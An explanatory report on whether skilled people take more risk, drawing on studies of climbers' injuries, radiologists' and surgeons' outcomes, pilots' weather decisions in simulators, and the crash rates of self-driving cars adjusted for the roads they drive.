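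Climbers consider both difficulty and stakes when they climb without a rope. *Risk Taking and Ethics in Rock Climbers* (Gonzalez and Conroy, 2016) lists the hardest roped and unroped climbs of six people. The last column counts the grade steps between the two climbs.

| Hardest roped climb | Hardest unroped climb | Steps easier |
|---|---|---|
| 5.10d | 5.9 | 4 |
| 5.11a | 5.6 | 8 |
| 5.11a | 5.7 | 7 |
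| 5.12d | 5.7 | 14 |
| 5.12d | 5.10a | 11 |
| 5.13a | 5.11d | 5 |

All six chose much easier routes when a fall could kill them. If they had all accepted the same risk, the margin would be similar for everyone, but it ranges from four to 14 steps. Some may be more cautious than others, or enjoy unroped climbing less. Better climbers don't clearly leave a smaller margin, although six people are too few to tell.

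### Confidence, experience and risk-taking

Llewellyn and Sanchez (2008), in *Individual differences and risk taking in rock climbing*, surveyed 116 active climbers about their ability, experience and risk-taking. They also measured impulsiveness, sensation seeking and self-efficacy (a person's belief in their own ability). Men and climbers with high self-efficacy tended to take greater risks. Sensation seeking and impulsiveness were only weakly associated with risk-taking, in the opposite direction to the one expected, and didn't improve the predictions once the other factors were included. Llewellyn and Sanchez suggest that confident climbers take calculated extra risks to challenge themselves.

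A related 2008 survey by Llewellyn and three colleagues measured confidence with ten items, including one on the ability to deal with the unexpected. According to *The Role of Self-Efficacy in the Antecedents of Climbing Related Injury*, by Jones, Milligan and Johnson, the survey found that climbers who were more confident in their ability climbed harder routes, climbed more often and took more risk.

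If confidence reflects skill, these results suggest that better climbers take more risk than weaker ones. But confident climbers may be less skilled than they think, and climbers who report taking risks may mean that a fall would have been serious, not that it was likely.

Schüler and Nakamura (2013), in *Does Flow Experience Lead to Risk?*, concluded that confidence leads to risky behaviour only in inexperienced people. They expected flow, a state of complete absorption in an activity, to raise people's confidence and so make them less aware of danger. They tested this in three groups:

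- **Kayakers.** Sixty-one people rated the danger of a river while sitting in their boats. Beginners who were more absorbed gave lower ratings, while experienced kayakers' ratings didn't depend on flow. Schüler and Nakamura call this underestimating the risk. But the average rating was 2.6 out of 7, compared with 1.3 from kayaking trainers, so the absorbed beginners were generally closer to the trainers' view than other beginners were.
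- **Outdoor climbers.** A researcher watched 79 climbers in Switzerland and counted the pieces of protection they skipped. Fifteen people skipped one or two, and those with more confidence were more likely to do so (a correlation of 0.36). However, the climbers rated their confidence after reaching the ground, when a successful climb might have raised it.
- **Indoor climbers.** Among 102 people with an average of five years' experience, confident climbers thought less about falling and injury. The relationship was clear at low and average levels of experience but not at high levels.

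Only the study of outdoor climbers recorded risky behaviour, and it didn't test whether experience made a difference. The other two support only the narrower conclusion that feeling absorbed or confident has less effect on how experienced people think about risk. Even that may not apply to all experts. In *Risk Judgments in Climbers*, Chamarro, Rovira and colleagues gave 16 scenarios to 134 applicants to the Spanish national team and their instructors, who had nearly 11 years' experience on average. These experts saw less risk in difficult climbing when a scenario included high confidence. They may have been right, since confidence is a reasonable clue to ability.

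Raue and colleagues watched 57 people in a German climbing gym and counted their mistakes, such as holding the rope in their teeth while clipping it or chatting while holding a partner's rope. More experienced climbers made more mistakes, mainly minor ones that could lead to an injury but usually don't. Only one mistake could have led directly to a fall, and the two climbers involved noticed it before either left the ground. The experienced climbers may have been tired from harder routes, or may have relaxed rules they thought unnecessary, which would make them less cautious in this respect, however skilled they were.

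*The psychology of rock climbing* (2025), a systematic review of 83 studies, concludes that better and more experienced climbers manage risk better and show less psychological and physical strain. Their injury rate could still stay the same as they improve if they also attempt more dangerous routes.

Gonzalez and Conroy interviewed 14 climbers, four of whom said they took more risks in climbing than they used to. Their reasons included greater confidence and a better understanding of which risks were real. The other ten didn't describe such a change, so the interviews aren't evidence that climbers generally become bolder.

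### Injuries by grade and experience

Most climbing injuries come from overuse rather than falls. Kovářová and colleagues cite a rate of 4.2 injuries per 1,000 hours among climbers in general, 93% of them overuse injuries such as inflamed finger tendons. Without overuse injuries, the rate is about 0.2 per 1,000 hours. They also cite a rate of 0.74 at World Cup competitions. World Cup climbers therefore seem much safer than ordinary climbers if overuse injuries count, but have nearly four times the injury rate if they don't. Neither comparison is fair unless the studies counted the same kinds of injury.

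Overuse injuries usually build up over months of training, so they aren't good evidence of the risk someone accepted on a particular route. Jones and colleagues suggest that confidence may protect climbers from acute injuries by helping them cope with stress, but lead to more overuse injuries because confident climbers train more.

Several surveys have found more injuries among better climbers. *Survey of injuries among Slovenian sport climbers* (2026) covered 191 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between the number of injuries they had and the difficulty of the routes they climbed. This correlation is weak, and hours climbed per week had the same correlation with injuries. Climbers on harder routes may therefore have had more injuries partly because they climbed more. The survey gives an overall rate of 5.2 injuries per 1,000 hours, but its correlations use injuries per climber rather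 than per hour. Half of the injuries were to fingers, which hard climbing can damage without a fall.

*Underfueled and overloaded* reports that 35.3% of advanced and elite climbers had an injury at the time of the survey, compared with 20.6% of beginners and intermediates. These figures are also per climber. If injuries lasted equally long in both groups and the better climbers climbed about 1.7 times as much, the two groups would have had the same injury rate per hour. The better climbers may also have kept climbing with injuries that would have made a beginner stop and rest.

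In South Africa, *Common neuromusculoskeletal injuries amongst rock climbers in the Western Cape* counted 371 injuries among 247 climbers in a year, an average of 1.5 each, and found the most injuries among professionals. That comparison doesn't adjust for the extra hours professionals spend climbing.

Kovářová and colleagues did ask 389 climbers, mostly Czech, about their hours. Those who spent more time bouldering (climbing low routes without a rope, above a mat) had more moderate or serious injuries. Injuries also increased with time spent lead climbing, but only up to about 60 hours a year, so the rate per hour must have fallen beyond that point. The most active climbers may have been more skilled, but they may also have chosen safer routes or been people who rarely get hurt.

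People who did more traditional climbing had fewer injuries, even though falls in that style can be longer. They may have chosen routes well within their ability, or spent less time on strenuous moves that damage fingers. The survey had no questions about grades, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Injuries per climber, per hour and per route

Suppose that 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts record their climbing for a year, and that all their injuries come from falls. The experts climb for five times as many hours as the novices, but they attempt fewer routes per hour because their routes are longer and require more rest.

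| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours climbed | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Routes attempted | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Injuries | 24 | 60 |
| Injuries per 1,000 climbers | 24 | 60 |
| Injuries per 1,000 hours | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Injuries per 1,000 routes | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The experts have 2.5 times as many injuries per climber as the novices, half as many per hour and 1.5 times as many per route. An insurer selling annual policies needs the rate per climber, and someone deciding how to spend an afternoon may want the rate per hour. The rate per route measures the risk of each attempt but doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the route. If novices would have had one injury per 1,000 attempts on the experts' routes, the experts' injury rate on those routes is less than a third of the novices' rate.

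The surveys above don't give injury rates per route. *Risk factors and injury prevention strategies for overuse injuries in adult climbers*, a review of 34 studies, found between 26 and 300 injuries per 100 climbers, over periods from six months to a whole career. Veteran climbers have had more years to get hurt, so career totals would make experience look dangerous even if the risk never changed.

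As in aviation, accident reports alone don't show how many people were unharmed. The US National Park Service describes most victims of climbing accidents in Yosemite as experienced, and says 60% had climbed for at least three years. If climbers with that much experience accounted for 80% of climbing days in the park, their risk per day would be less than 40% of other climbers' risk. If they accounted for 40% of the days, their risk would be more than twice that of other climbers. The Park Service doesn't count climbers and can only estimate a total of 25,000 to 50,000 climber-days a year.

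### Falls on easier routes

According to Chamarro and colleagues, reviews published in 2011 and 2012 concluded that falls on easier routes were the main risk factor for climbers. The 2012 review, *The epidemiology of injury in mountaineering, rock and ice climbing*, also found that most injuries in sport climbing, which uses fixed protection, came from overstraining the arms and hands. Most injuries in alpine climbing, which takes place on mountain routes, came from falls and affected the legs.

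Easier routes may be dangerous because they have more ledges to hit in a fall or less protection, or because climbers pay less attention on them. But most people can climb only fairly easy routes, so those routes could have the most accidents even if each attempt were safer than one on a harder route.

Austrian rescue records show that climbing accidents often begin with something other than a difficult move. *Rock Climbing Emergencies in the Austrian Alps* covers 1,217 people with acute injuries between 2005 and 2018, including 894 who fell. Rockfall preceded 229 of the falls, a stumble 146, a broken handhold or foothold 143, and a mistake in handling the rope 138. Skill can reduce some of these dangers, for example by helping a climber recognize loose rock, but moving to an easier grade doesn't necessarily avoid them.

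### Missing climbers and uncertain causes

Climbers usually report their own ability, often as the hardest grade they have ever climbed. That grade may come from a route they practised for weeks or climbed when they were much fitter. They also report their injuries from memory. *Rock climbing injury rates and associated risk factors in a general climbing population* (2009) asked a random sample of 606 Swedish association members about the previous year and a half, and 63% gave usable replies. Kovářová and colleagues recruited through social media groups, where people with a recent injury may have been more willing to answer.

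Surveys leave out climbers who have died. Kovářová and colleagues cite an average of 3.43 deaths a year among the Czech Mountaineering Association's 18,000 members. At that rate, about 0.4% would die over 20 years, too few to have much effect on a survey of finger injuries. The missing deaths matter more in studies of unroped climbing, where a single mistake can be fatal. Surveys can also miss climbers who quit after an injury or a frightening fall. They probably outnumber those who died, and their absence may make veterans look safer.

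A survey taken at one time cannot show whether confidence leads to risk-taking, because climbers may have become confident after taking risks and having nothing go wrong. Researchers could learn more by following the same climbers from their first year and recording each route, fall and injury.

### Do experienced climbers keep a steady risk?

Experienced climbers tend to climb harder routes. In the Slovenian survey, the correlation between experience and difficulty was 0.55, much stronger than the correlation between difficulty and injuries. There is also some evidence for Fuller's theory that people hold difficulty constant relative to their ability. Among Schüler and Nakamura's indoor climbers, experience had no significant correlation with how well a route's demands matched the climber's skill. But that measure gave low scores both to routes that were too hard and to those that were too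 easy, so it could have missed a change from one to the other.

The evidence on perceived risk is mixed. Experience had no significant correlation with thoughts of danger in the same group. But in the gym studied by Raue and colleagues, climbers' estimates of their chance of falling were 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional year of experience, even though the researchers had asked everyone to choose routes that suited their ability.

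The claim that risk stays steady is plausible but largely untested for actual injuries. The surveys mostly find more injuries per climber at higher grades, but many of these are overuse injuries, and better climbers may spend more time climbing. A direct test would compare fall injuries per route attempted among climbers of different ability and record the protection on each route.

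## Studies that give experts and novices the same cases

Climbers choose their own routes, so an expert with few injuries may be skilled or may just pick safe climbs. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by studying tasks that people didn't choose for themselves. Some hospitals assign patients to doctors almost at random, and a flight simulator can give every pilot the same weather.

### Radiologists and pneumonia

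Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2021) used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on when the patient arrives and who is free, so assignment is close to random among patients who come to the same place at similar times.

To check this, the researchers tested whether patient characteristics that strongly predicted a missed case of pneumonia also predicted which radiologist would read the X-ray. The characteristics predicted this only weakly. In the full data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia often had slightly different patients from those who diagnosed it rarely. The differences were negligible at some sites where patients' ages were well balanced between radiologists, and the main results held there too.

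The study uses hospital records to calculate two rates for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients the radiologist diagnoses with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share who go home without a diagnosis but return with pneumonia within ten days. Unnecessary diagnoses don't show up in the records, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia.

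Diagnosis rates and miss rates both varied widely among radiologists. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise her chance of being diagnosed with pneumonia from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving her from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise her chance of going home with undetected pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia at higher rates also had higher miss rates. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those who diagnosed more of it would miss less. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

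### Separating skill from the threshold for diagnosis

Random allotment gives every radiologist about the same share of patients with pneumonia. The two observed rates are then enough to compare the outcomes that nobody can observe:

- detected cases = all cases − missed cases
- false alarms = diagnoses − detected cases = diagnoses + missed cases − all cases

The total number of cases is unknown, but it is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of any comparison. The table shows four invented radiologists with 1,000 patients each. Hospital records would supply the first two columns of numbers, and the other two assume that 70 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

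| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Missed cases | Detected cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 65 | 25 |
| B | 120 | 15 | 55 | 65 |
| C | 120 | 2 | 68 | 52 |
| D | 85 | 17 | 53 | 32 |

B detects fewer cases than A and raises more false alarms, so B is less skilled. D is also less skilled than A. D makes five fewer diagnoses but detects 12 fewer cases, so D raises seven more false alarms. If 80 patients had pneumonia instead of 70, everyone would have ten more detected cases and ten fewer false alarms, so these comparisons would not change.

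A and C can't be ranked, because C detects more cases but also raises more false alarms. C may have the same skill as A but diagnose pneumonia more readily.

A graph with false alarms on the horizontal axis and detected cases on the vertical axis shows the same thing. A radiologist who lowers the threshold for diagnosis moves up and to the right along a curve, and greater skill raises the whole curve. C is above and to the right of A, so one curve could pass through both. B is to the right of A but below it, so B can't be on A's curve, which rises to the right.

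Chan and colleagues added assumptions about how radiologists' impressions relate to disease so that they could measure skill and thresholds, not just rank some pairs of radiologists. In their model, the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition averages 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

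Economists often use this kind of random assignment to estimate the effect of a treatment, assuming that all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in their threshold for treating them. Here, patients of radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often are more likely to come back with it, because those radiologists tend to be less skilled. Under the economists' assumption, the same pattern would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it.

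### Why a less skilled radiologist may rightly diagnose more

The model also estimates that radiologists, on average, treat a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist with this weight should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 6.71), or 13%. The weight was 5.60 at the 10th percentile and 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to cut-offs of about 15% and 11%.

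Imagine a less skilled radiologist with the average weight who can sort 1,000 X-rays into only three groups:

| Radiologist's impression | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Doubtful | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Looks clear | 850 | 17 | 2% |

The doubtful group is above the 13% cut-off, so this radiologist should diagnose all 150 patients in the first two groups. Doing so produces 97 false alarms and 17 missed cases. If we count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed case as 6.71, the total harm is 211. Diagnosing only the 50 patients with strong signs would cut false alarms to 15 but raise missed cases to 35, for a total of 250.

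A more skilled colleague can resolve most of the doubtful X-rays. Suppose this colleague diagnoses pneumonia in 80 patients, 62 of whom have it, and misses eight cases, for a total harm of 72. If a hospital ordered the first radiologist to diagnose pneumonia as rarely as this colleague does, patients would be worse off. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about real guidelines. In their model, requiring all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate may do harm, while improving their accuracy could bring much larger gains.

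The first radiologist in this example seems more cautious, making almost twice as many diagnoses, but both give a missed case the same weight, and the extra diagnoses are a response to poor information. An observer could also mistake poor information for caution in a novice climber who turns back at the first cloud because they can't tell which clouds matter.

Radiologists who were older or read more chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. The more skilled ones wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, so effort may account for part of their skill. They also tended to put less weight on missed cases. This rare direct evidence about skill and caution suggests that skilled radiologists are a little less cautious about missing disease. That doesn't make them careless, because unnecessary antibiotics can also harm patients. The radiologists couldn't choose which X-rays they read, so the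 study can't show whether the skilled ones would have volunteered for harder cases.

Earlier research on doctors' decisions usually allowed doctors to differ in skill or in preferences, but not both. Some economists assumed that all doctors were equally skilled, which makes every difference in behaviour look like a difference in preferences, while others assumed that all had the same preferences. Currie and Macleod (2018) divided skill into diagnosing patients and performing procedures. They found better health outcomes among doctors whose decisions responded more to information about the patient's condition. A surgeon who performs procedures very well can therefore still get poor results by operating on the wrong patients.

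### Patients allotted to two training programmes

In *Returns to physician human capital*, Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010) studied nearly 30,000 patients randomly assigned to clinical teams from two academic institutions, one among the top medical schools in the United States and the other ranked lower. The teams shared facilities and support staff, so neither group had a better-equipped hospital.

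Patients of the higher-ranked institution's doctors had stays that were 10–25% shorter and cheaper, but their health outcomes were no better. The estimates were precise enough to make a large difference in outcomes unlikely. According to J-PAL's *Returns to Physician Human Capital in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomized trials, neither deaths nor readmissions depended on which programme the team came from.

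The difference in cost came largely from diagnostic tests and was greatest for serious conditions, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Returns to Physician Human Capital*. Doctors from the lower-ranked programme ordered more tests and took longer to order them. Doyle and colleagues suggest that these doctors used the extra time and tests to make up for slower judgement.

The two groups were equally skilled if skill means only the chance of a good outcome, but the higher-ranked programme's doctors were better if it also includes speed and cost. A safety record would not show this difference even when the cases are identical, because weaker performers can sometimes protect their results by spending more on each case. Greater caution could also explain the extra tests, but slower judgement fits the delays better, because a cautious doctor would probably order tests early.

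Patients were assigned at random but doctors were not, so the top programme may have trained its doctors better, or it may have recruited people who were already quicker. J-PAL's summary leaves open whether other doctors could learn to work the same way.

### Surgeons' age and emergency operations

Patients are rarely assigned to surgeons at random, so Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues studied operations in which patients and surgeons have little chance to choose each other in *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (2018). They examined 20 types of major surgery on Medicare patients aged 65 to 99 between 2011 and 2014, including only emergency, urgent and trauma admissions with surgery within three days of arrival. This left 892,187 patients and 45,826 surgeons.

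Adjusted death rates fell steadily with the surgeon's age, from 6.6% for patients of surgeons under 40 to 6.5% for those in their forties, 6.4% in their fifties and 6.3% at 60 or over. The analysis compared surgeons within the same hospital and adjusted for the type of operation, 27 other illnesses patients might have and how many operations each surgeon did. If age caused the difference, there would be one fewer death for every 333 operations with the youngest surgeons doing as well as the oldest.

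Kelz and colleagues also found a 0.3-percentage-point gap between new and experienced surgeons after their fullest matching, but they had too few patients to rule out chance. The trend in Tsugawa's much larger data is unlikely to be due to chance.

Older surgeons' advantage was clearest among the patients at highest risk, where one would expect skill to matter most. But the size of the advantage did not differ significantly between risk groups, so the data don't establish that experience matters more for dangerous cases.

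Even in an emergency, the match between patient and surgeon may not be random. A patient with a ruptured bowel at midnight gets whoever is on duty, but a patient with a broken hip may wait a day or two, which gives the hospital time to find a particular surgeon. The surgeon on duty can also call in a senior colleague when an operation looks difficult. Hospitals may give junior surgeons more nights and weekends, when patients may be sicker and fewer staff are available. Tsugawa and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week, but not for the hour. Surgeons can also decide not to operate, and the data include only patients who had surgery.

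Patients' recorded characteristics differed little with the surgeon's age. Their predicted risk of death was similar, and older surgeons' patients were slightly younger, slightly less likely to have heart failure and slightly more likely to have diabetes. Tsugawa and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences between patients could still bias the result in either direction.

A stricter study would compare all patients who arrived while an older surgeon was on duty with all who arrived while a younger one was, regardless of who operated or whether anyone did. The comparison would still be fair only if hospitals drew up the duty rota without regard to how difficult they expected the cases to be.

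For planned operations, the researchers found no relationship between a surgeon's age and patients' deaths. They suggest that hospitals assign more complicated planned cases to older surgeons, which would hide the benefit of experience. That would support the idea that experts do harder work, at least within planned surgery. It doesn't necessarily contradict Kelz's finding that new surgeons had riskier patients overall, because emergencies made up so much of the new surgeons' work. A simpler possible explanation is that experience matters less when the team has time to prepare.

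The emergency results also don't prove that surgeons improve with age. Less skilled surgeons may have moved from operating to research or administration by age 60. Younger surgeons may also have had less practice in training because of limits on trainees' working hours.

### Peer ratings of surgeons' technique

The studies discussed so far infer skill from results or use age as a substitute. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) measured skill directly. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was. Average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

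The researchers then compared the ratings with the risk-adjusted outcomes of 10,343 patients. Complications affected 14.5% of patients whose surgeons were in the bottom quarter for skill and 5.2% of those whose surgeons were in the top quarter. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively. The death rates are much less certain than the complication rates, because even at the higher rate only about 27 of the 10,343 patients would have died.

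The raters saw technique but not outcomes, so a surgeon couldn't get a high rating just by having healthy patients. But an easy patient can make anyone's technique look smoother, and each rating came from a single operation that the surgeon had picked. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to surgeons, so the comparison of complications still depended on statistical adjustment. If the best surgeons took patients who were riskier in unrecorded ways, the true benefit of skill would be larger than it appears.

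*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found that the same ratings were much less predictive of complications after a different operation, sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach but doesn't have to rejoin the bowel.

| Bypass skill rating | Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | Operating time | Obesity operations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 5.7% | 76 minutes | 240 |
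| Middle half | 6.4% | 90 minutes | 147 |
| Bottom quarter | 5.5% | 88 minutes | 105 |

The top-rated surgeons were faster but no safer. The simpler operation may leave less room for skill to matter, or skill at one procedure may not transfer to another. With only five surgeons in each of the top and bottom groups, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. In the table, the top-rated surgeons did more than twice as many operations as the bottom-rated ones, so practised teams may partly explain the original result.

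Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, found that the ratings of bypass technique were unrelated to patients' weight loss and most other outcomes a year after surgery. A letter in the journal that published the original study, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the study's finding may not hold for operations with less standard techniques, where choosing the right approach could matter as much as carrying it out well.

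### Pilots in the same worsening weather

Surgeons in these studies have a patient to operate on and radiologists have an X-ray to read, but pilots can decide to turn back. A flight simulator lets researchers observe that decision while giving every pilot the same weather.

Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, tested 32 pilots from the University of Illinois who had no instrument rating and a median of about 60 hours' experience. Each pilot flew a simulated solo trip of about 85 nautical miles in weather just good enough for visual flight. After about 45 minutes, visibility fell to two miles and the cloud base to 1,500 feet, below the legal minimum. The pilots then had five minutes to decide whether to divert. Twenty-two flew on and ten diverted.

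The two groups had similar flying experience but judged the weather and themselves differently. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had flown on overestimated visibility by 1.4 miles on average, while those who had diverted were right on average. The first group's average estimate of 3.4 miles was above the three miles that US visual flight rules usually require, so many of them may have believed they were within the rules. They also rated their own skill and judgement higher than the diverting pilots did (4.64 out of 7, against 4.25) and thought weather caused a smaller share of accidents (34% against 50%).

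Pilots could continue because they are poor at judging visibility or overrate themselves, without being any more willing to take risks. The pilots who continued said they took risks slightly less often than the others did, though that difference could be due to chance. But they estimated the visibility only after deciding to continue, and some may have remembered the weather as better than it was to justify their decision.

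Visibility estimates, self-rated skill and reported risk-taking together classified 87% of the pilots correctly. That figure is less impressive because Wiegmann and Goh picked these three factors from eight using the same 32 pilots, and guessing that every pilot would continue would have been right 69% of the time. The finding about experience is also limited, because even the most experienced pilot had only about 260 hours.

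Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, varied when bad weather appeared and measured how far pilots flew into it before diverting. More experienced pilots turned back sooner. If experience mainly made people bolder, we would expect the opposite, but the result could mean either that experienced pilots were more cautious or that they recognized the danger earlier.

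Pilots who met bad weather early in the flight flew longer into it than those who met it near their destination, and they also had more optimistic estimates of the conditions. If reluctance to waste the effort already spent drove their decisions, the pilots near their destination should have pressed on further, because they had put more time and effort into the trip. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on poor assessment of the weather than on motivation. Other simulator experiments have found that pilots who have already flown further are more inclined to continue, so the effort already spent may still play some part.

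### Separating pilots' judgement from their willingness to land

Researchers can't tell poor judgement of the weather from a high tolerance for risk if each pilot makes only one decision. They can better distinguish the two by presenting safe and unsafe conditions repeatedly and applying signal detection theory, which uses the same logic as the study of radiologists. *Crisp and Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory and Pilot Weather Judgment* (Coyne, 2004) applied this approach to flights into cloud. In *Age and Expertise Effects in Aviation Decision Making and Flight Control* (2010), 72 instrument-rated pilots decided whether to land on each of three simulated approaches with different amounts of fog.

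The theory measures sensitivity by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that safe and unsafe conditions make on a pilot. A separate number, the criterion, is how good conditions have to seem before the pilot will land. A low d′ reflects poor judgement of conditions, while a pilot with a lenient criterion is more willing to land.

*Higher Landing Accuracy in Expert Pilots is Associated with Lower Activity*, a brain-imaging study of 20 pilots, found that pilots with instructor or airline qualifications made the right decision 80% of the time, compared with 62% for pilots who had only an instrument rating. The average d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of cases apart, was 3.62 for the more expert group and 0.98 for the other. The less expert pilots also more often chose to land when they should not have.

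Low sensitivity alone could produce these extra landings, even if the pilots aren't reckless. Suppose that impressions follow bell curves and that each pilot sets the criterion halfway between the average impressions of safe and unsafe conditions. A pilot with a d′ of 3.62 would then land in about 4% of unsafe conditions, and one with a d′ of 0.98 in about 31%. To get down to 4%, the second pilot would have to refuse about 80% of the safe landings too. Less able pilots thus have to give up many more safe landings to be equally safe, and they could crash more often even if they give a crash the same weight.

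Pilots may not use the same criteria in the air as in a simulator, because nobody in a simulator can die. Udo-Imeh, in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, warns against extrapolating from simulators to real flights. A simulator also lacks most of the reasons to keep going. Wiegmann and Goh's pilots were paid $6 an hour and had no family or parked car waiting at the destination. In the model of task choice, only the ratio of the reward to the loss matters, so behaviour would stay realistic if a simulator shrank both by the same proportion. There is no reason to expect that it does, so the 22 pilots who flew on might have chosen differently in a real flight.

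## Crash rates of self-driving cars on harder roads

Self-driving cars, unlike simulated aircraft, have real crashes, and their operators know how many miles the cars have driven. Operators also decide where and when the cars may drive, usually starting with easier roads and adding harder ones as the system improves. The cars' records should therefore show how a machine's crash rate changes when its work gets harder.

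### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system may drive, such as types of road, weather, hours and places. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in US cities. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a paper written entirely by Waymo employees, reports that by mid-2024 the company's domain covered nearly all roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, except freeways (motorways). The cars didn't operate when rain, fog or blowing sand passed certain thresholds.

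A self-driving car that uses only easy roads looks safer than it is when compared with people who drive everywhere. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million miles on easy roads and five times on hard ones, and split their driving equally, for an average of three. A car that crashes twice per million miles but drives only on easy roads looks a third safer than they do, although it crashes twice as often as they do on those roads. Expert surgeons have the opposite problem, because their hard cases make them look worse than they are. If engineers then improve the car until it crashes half as often as people on every road, and the operator moves 80% of its driving to hard roads, its crash rate will rise from 2.0 to 2.1.

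### Driver assistance on freeways

Early statistics on driver-assistance systems had this problem. From 2018 to 2023, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Goodall (2024) reports in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that until November 2022 drivers used this level of automation almost exclusively on freeways. Up to early 2021, the quarterly rates averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 43% lower than the 48.7 without it in cars using other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

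*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted for road type, using a study of where people drove the same car models. Autopilot's crash-rate advantage shrank to 10%, so most of it had come from the types of road where drivers used Autopilot.

The choice of comparison group also mattered. In January 2023, Tesla merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot and revised its past figures. The revision increased Autopilot's reported advantage for the first quarter of 2021 from 51% to 79%. The merged rate was close to the old rate for cars using no safety features, even though a survey of cars from several makers had found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. Goodall couldn't determine why from the published data.

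### Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same cities

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and US regulators require it to report crashes. Its researchers compare its crashes per mile with the rate of police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of fault, and they raise the human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

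They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash, but the total mileage includes the miles both of them drove. US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with the first figure would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it was.

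The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with any injury. The table shows crashes with any injury per million miles.

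| Location | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Human drivers' crash rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 1.2 times as high. Some of this gap may arise because people report injuries more fully in one city than in the other. To the extent that reporting doesn't explain the gap, whatever makes San Francisco's streets dangerous for human drivers affects Waymo's cars much less.

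### Human crash rates reweighted to the same streets

Even within a city, taxis don't drive on the same streets as everyone else. Chen and colleagues divided each area into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's mileage there:

benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total Waymo miles

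This is standardization, as in the earlier example of the novice and the expert. It matches the overall mix of miles by place, whereas the NTSB matched individual flights by place, time and weather. The table shows the reweighted human crash rate divided by the ordinary one, based on 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024.

| Crashes with | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
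| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

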